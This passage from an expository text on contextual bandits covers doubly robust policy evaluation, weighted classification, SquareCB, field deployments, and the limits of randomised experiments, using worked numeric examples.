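A firm could also train a model to predict the reward of each action, then average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. This is plain supervised learning, and its estimates are less noisy, but any systematic error in the model goes straight into the result. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two methods with the same kind of correction that Ulichney and Coston use when the mix of cases changes. If q̂ is the model and p̂ the recorded probability, the formula is:

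$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q\big(x_i,\pi(x_i)\big) \;+\; \frac{\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_i)=a_i]}{\hat p_i}\,\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the model predicts that 6% of visitors would buy after seeing B, when the true figure is 8%. Of 1,000 visitors, 100 saw B and 8 of them bought, 2 more than the model predicted. Each extra purchase counts ten times, which adds 20 purchases per 1,000 visitors and raises the estimate from 6% to 8%.

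Now suppose a software bug shows B to 20% of visitors while the log still records 10%. Then 200 visitors see B and 16 buy. The three methods give these estimates for always showing B:

| Method | Log records the right probability | Log records 10% instead of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 6% | 6% |
| Weights alone | 8% | 16% |
| Doubly robust | 8% | 10% |

Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average product of two errors. The first is the model's error, here −2 points. The second is 1 − p/p̂, here 1 − 0.2/0.1 = −1. Their product, +2 points, is the gap between the 10% estimate and the true 8%. The bias is zero if either error is zero, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust.

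The method can also reduce noise, but how much depends on the outcome. It hardly helps the shop, because most of the noise comes from whether each visitor happens to buy, which no model can predict. It helps much more for a wholesaler whose customers each order about $500 of goods a week, with $100 of random variation. If the wholesaler tried a new catalogue on a random 10% of 1,000 customers, the weighted estimate of average orders would have a margin of error of about $95. Using the method with a model that is off by $50 would reduce the margin to about $22.

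To check the theory, Dudík and colleagues took nine public classification data sets, where the right answer for every case is known, and revealed the result of only one randomly chosen answer per case. They repeated this 500 times for each data set. The weighted and doubly robust estimates were both unbiased, and the doubly robust ones varied less. A linear model on its own had a much larger bias.

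### Choosing an action as a classification problem

The shop can also use its log to look for the best policy. Bianca Zadrozny showed in 2003 that this search is itself a supervised learning problem, according to Fernández-Loría and Provost. For each visitor, the shop treats the offer she saw as the correct label and gives the example a weight equal to the reward divided by the probability of that offer. It then trains a classifier to get as much weight right as possible:

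$$\hat\pi \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i}{p_i}\;\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_i)=a_i]$$

Dividing this by n gives the policy's estimated value, so the best classifier is also the policy with the highest estimated value.

In the shop's log, returning visitors bought 36 times after seeing A, with a total weight of 40, and 6 times after seeing B, with a total weight of 60. A classifier that must choose one label for them will choose B. For new visitors, the weights are 30 for A and 20 for B, so it will choose A. Many of the individual labels are wrong, because some people who bought after seeing A would also have bought after seeing B. But the weights make the labels right on average, and any classification method that accepts weights can use the weighted labels.

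This method gives visitors who didn't buy a weight of zero, so it discards most of the log. Beygelzimer and Langford's Offset Tree also learns from those visitors. With two offers, it treats a reward below one half as evidence for the other offer, and with more than two it runs a knockout tournament between pairs.

They tested these methods on 13 classification data sets, again revealing only one result per case. On 11 of them, weighted classification made fewer errors than the best of four methods that predict the reward of each action. The Offset Tree also beat those four on 11 data sets, and did about as well as weighted classification overall. None of the data sets were records of real business decisions, and the researchers say such records are rarely public.

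Turning the problem into classification can magnify the classifier's errors. Beygelzimer and Langford prove that, with k actions, the Offset Tree's policy can be up to k − 1 times further from the best possible result than the classifier it uses. With ten offers, a classifier that is 1 point short of the best could produce a policy that is 9 points short. They also prove that no other way of reducing the problem to two-way classification has a better guarantee, and conclude that learning when only the chosen action's result is visible is inherently different from standard supervised learning. Such problems do reduce to supervised learning, but a firm needs more data or a better classifier than it would if it saw every action's result.

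### SquareCB

Valuing or training a policy from a log assumes that someone has already chosen how much to randomise. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) presents SquareCB, a method that makes this choice for each customer while it learns. It can use any regression method that updates after each case, such as a neural network trained as data arrive. The paper uses losses instead of rewards, so lower is better.

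Suppose a phone company can make one of K offers to each customer whose contract is ending, and the loss is 1 if the customer leaves and 0 if not. For each customer, SquareCB does the following:

1. The model predicts the loss for each offer from the customer's features.
2. The algorithm finds the offer with the lowest predicted loss, b.
3. It gives every other offer a a probability that shrinks as its predicted loss ŷ_a rises above the lowest one:

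$$p_a \;=\; \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,(\hat y_a - \hat y_b)}$$

4. It gives the rest of the probability to b.
5. It draws an offer at random with these probabilities, makes it, and records whether the customer leaves.
6. The model trains on this customer's features, offer and loss.

Larger values of the setting γ make the algorithm explore less. Suppose three offers have predicted losses of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20, and γ is 100. The algorithm chooses the 0.12 offer with probability 1/(3 + 100 × 0.02) = 1/5, or 0.20, and the 0.20 offer with probability 1/(3 + 100 × 0.10) = 1/13, or about 0.08. It chooses the offer with the lowest predicted loss with the remaining probability, about 0.72.

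If the predictions are right, exploring raises the average loss for such customers from 0.10 to about 0.112, so the company would lose about one extra customer in 85. A simpler method would pick an offer at random for a fixed share of customers, trying the 0.20 offer as often as the 0.12 offer. SquareCB tries the 0.12 offer more than twice as often as the 0.20 offer, which makes sense because the 0.12 offer could be the best if the predictions are slightly wrong.

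Foster and Rakhlin's proof starts with a single round. Whatever the true losses are, a customer's expected regret is at most:

$$\frac{2K}{\gamma} \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{4}\times\big(\text{expected squared error of the prediction for the chosen action}\big)$$

The first part is the cost of exploring and the second is the cost of trusting a model that is still wrong. The model only has to be accurate about the actions the algorithm takes, and the algorithm sees the results of exactly those actions. The theorem adds up the rounds and chooses γ to balance the two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ:

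$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\le\; 4\sqrt{K\,T\,\text{Reg}_{\text{Sq}}(T)} \;+\; 8\sqrt{K\,T\,\log(2/\delta)}$$

Reg_Sq(T) measures how well the supervised learning went. It is the model's total squared error over T customers, minus that of the best candidate rule. With 1,000 candidate rules, some regression methods keep it below 2 log(1,000), or about 14, regardless of the number of customers.

With three offers, a million customers and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 52,000 customers lost unnecessarily, or 5.2 in every 100, which is not very reassuring for a company that would lose 10 in 100 anyway. With 100 million customers it falls to 0.52 in every 100, because the limit on total regret grows only with the square root of T. The limit also grows with the square root of K, so choosing among 300 offers instead of three makes it about ten times larger. Actual regret is usually well below these limits.

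### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds however the mix of customers changes, even if an opponent picks who comes next. Such changes, called covariate shift, can invalidate an ordinary model's test results. But the theorem assumes that a single rule in the candidate set gives the true average loss for every customer and offer throughout. A price war that changes how customers respond to the same discount would break this assumption.

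The candidate set might also omit the true rule. Foster and Rakhlin show that if the best candidate is wrong by at most ε, the limit on regret rises by about 5ε√K per customer. With three offers and ε = 0.01, the increase is about 0.087 per customer, and unlike the rest of the limit, it doesn't shrink as more customers arrive. A company with a poor model could therefore run SquareCB for years without approaching the best policy.

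Few kinds of model have good guarantees when they are updated after every case. *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) shows that a firm can do nearly as well with ordinary regression on stored data, retraining only each time the data have roughly doubled. For a million customers, that means about 20 training runs. However, this method requires customers to come from one fixed distribution, so it lacks the protection against a changing mix of customers that updating after every case can provide.

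Offers also cost money. Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, train one model to predict each action's reward and another to predict its cost. They combine the predictions into a single score that weights cost more heavily when the firm has overspent, then run SquareCB on that score. Total spending can still exceed the budget, but their guarantee limits by how much.

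### Results from the field

The best-known early case is Yahoo's news page. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), Lihong Li and colleagues used LinUCB to choose which story to feature for each reader. LinUCB fits a linear model for each story, adds a bonus to stories whose estimates are still uncertain, and shows the one with the highest total. On a log of 33 million events, it got an estimated 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored readers' features. The estimate was possible because Yahoo had shown stories at random to some readers. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) describes how Microsoft's Bing used similar logs for advertising. Engineers randomly varied the settings that decide which ads appear above the search results, then reweighted the records to estimate how other settings would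 have changed clicks and revenue.

More recent reports come from live tests. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a test on 6 million users of Dream11, a fantasy sports platform, in February and March 2025. A bandit repeatedly updated the list of contests each user saw, and the researchers compared the results with those from the platform's existing list. In the reward, short-term engagement and long-term retention each had half the weight of revenue. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) used LinUCB to reorder the rows of suggested items on a busy shopping site's product pages. In a test of almost two weeks on 30% of the site's traffic, the LinUCB order got a higher share of clicks than a fixed, rule-based order.

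The shopping test shows that the bandit is better than a fixed order, which is a fairly weak baseline. An ordinary click model trained on old logs might also have beaten the fixed order, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from exploring. Measuring this would require a third group of visitors who saw an order chosen by such a model.

*Designing for the Next Click* also argues that firms can't compare bandit algorithms offline, because logs contain only the results of the policy in use. This is true of the paper's own logs but not of logs in general. LinUCB always shows the option with the highest total, so the other options have no chance of being shown, and reweighting the data can't make up for their missing results. If the site chose at random for even a few per cent of visitors, it could use its logs to estimate how well other policies would perform.

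*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a system that chose among five push messages using LinUCB but sent a random message 10% of the time, so every message had at least a 2% chance. The random messages let the researchers compare different rewards for training the system. The paper also warns about small logs. In an earlier analysis of the same kind of system, none of the alternative rewards beat the policy already in use once the researchers calculated the margins of error correctly.

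A firm that has never run a bandit can start with data from its old experiments, because a test that assigns two versions at random has known assignment probabilities. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses such data to estimate whether a contextual bandit would do better than the fixed test before the firm builds one. This estimate is useful because a new bandit has to explore most at the start, when it has the least data, so its early results can be worse than those of the system it replaces.

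Bandits are still less common than ordinary models. In 2021, Fernández-Loría and Provost observed that firms deployed trained models much more often than systems that keep learning, and that few firms could run systems that manage exploration as they go. The algorithms in use also lag behind theory. In 2020, Foster and Rakhlin knew of no large deployment of a general-purpose algorithm with the best possible regret, and LinUCB, which two of the systems described here use, dates from 2010.

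### Effects that build up over many steps

A contextual bandit treats each decision as separate, but an offer today can change what a customer does next month. Suppose a customer spends $20 a week at full price. If the shop gives her a discount, she spends $30 this week, but she stocks up and spends only $6 next week. A bandit that scores each offer by that week's spending will choose the discount, even though the shop makes $36 over the two weeks instead of $40.

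Randomising works less well for a sequence of decisions than for a single choice. With three possible offers a week for 12 weeks, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible sequences. If the shop picks each week's offer at random, a customer has one chance in 531,441 of getting the sequence the shop wants to evaluate. In a log of a million customers, about two would match, and each would have a weight of 531,441. Beygelzimer and Langford note the same problem with their guarantee, where the factor k − 1 becomes k to the power of the number of steps. They conclude that progress on such problems needs additional assumptions.

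Reinforcement learning, the method Ng used for his helicopter, usually makes one. It assumes that a short description of the customer's current situation, called the state, contains everything about the past that matters. The value of an action with h weeks left is then this week's reward plus the value of the best action in the state it leads to:

$$Q_h(s,a) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \max_{a'} Q_{h-1}(s',a')\,\big]$$

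The shop no longer needs customers who received a whole sequence of offers. It can learn each step from every customer who was once in the relevant state, then combine the steps. In the example, it would learn that a customer who has stocked up spends only $6, then compare $20 + $20 with $30 + $6.

A regression model can estimate Q, so much of the method is still supervised learning. But the label is now a recorded reward plus the model's own estimate of later rewards, so an error in that estimate carries over into the estimates for earlier steps. If the state leaves out something important, such as whether a customer has learned to wait for discounts, the estimates will be wrong no matter how much data the shop has.

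Sometimes a firm can avoid the problem by redefining the action or the reward. The shop could assign each customer at random to one of three 12-week programmes and record total spending, which turns the task back into a bandit problem. It would have to wait 12 weeks for each label, and could compare only the programmes it had thought of. It could also include something that predicts later spending in the reward, as Dream11 did with retention, but this is a proxy label and can mislead the firm like any other.

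### Customers who affect each other

Randomisation also gives the wrong answer when one customer's offer changes another's outcome. Suppose a taxi app has 100 cars and 200 people considering a ride. At full price 60% of people request a car, and with a discount 90% do. If the app gives the discount to a random half, 90 people with the discount and 60 without it request a car. With 100 cars for 150 requests, two thirds of requests succeed, so 60 people with the discount get a ride compared with 40 without.

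If the app gave everyone the discount, it would pay for it without getting any extra rides, although the test seems to show that the discount raises rides by half. There are 100 cars, and 180 people compete for them if everyone gets the discount and 120 if nobody does, so there are 100 rides either way. In the test, the people with the discount took cars from the others.

The probabilities in the log are correct, so neither weighting nor SquareCB would reveal the mistake. The app could instead randomise prices by city or by evening, so that everyone competing for the same cars gets the same price. But it would have a few dozen cities to learn from instead of millions of riders, so the estimates would be much noisier. Sellers in an online marketplace and advertisers bidding for the same space affect each other in the same way.

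### Actions that a firm can't randomise

Some actions are too expensive to try. A retailer can't open warehouses in random places to see which ones are profitable, and a bank can't lend a random company a billion dollars. A firm might also make a decision only once, such as whether to merge with a rival. All the guarantees in this area depend on the number of rounds, and they are vacuous when there is only one.

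Other experiments are illegal or plainly wrong. A firm can't test the effect of race on prices by charging people of different races different prices. American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, so refusing good applicants at random would be hard to defend. Approving extra applicants at random is much easier to defend. Doctors may randomly assign patients to one of two treatments when they don't know which is better, but they may not withhold a treatment they know works.

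Borrowers also bear some of the losses when a lender experiments, as they do with random approvals. The regret formula includes only the firm's losses unless someone adds the borrowers'.
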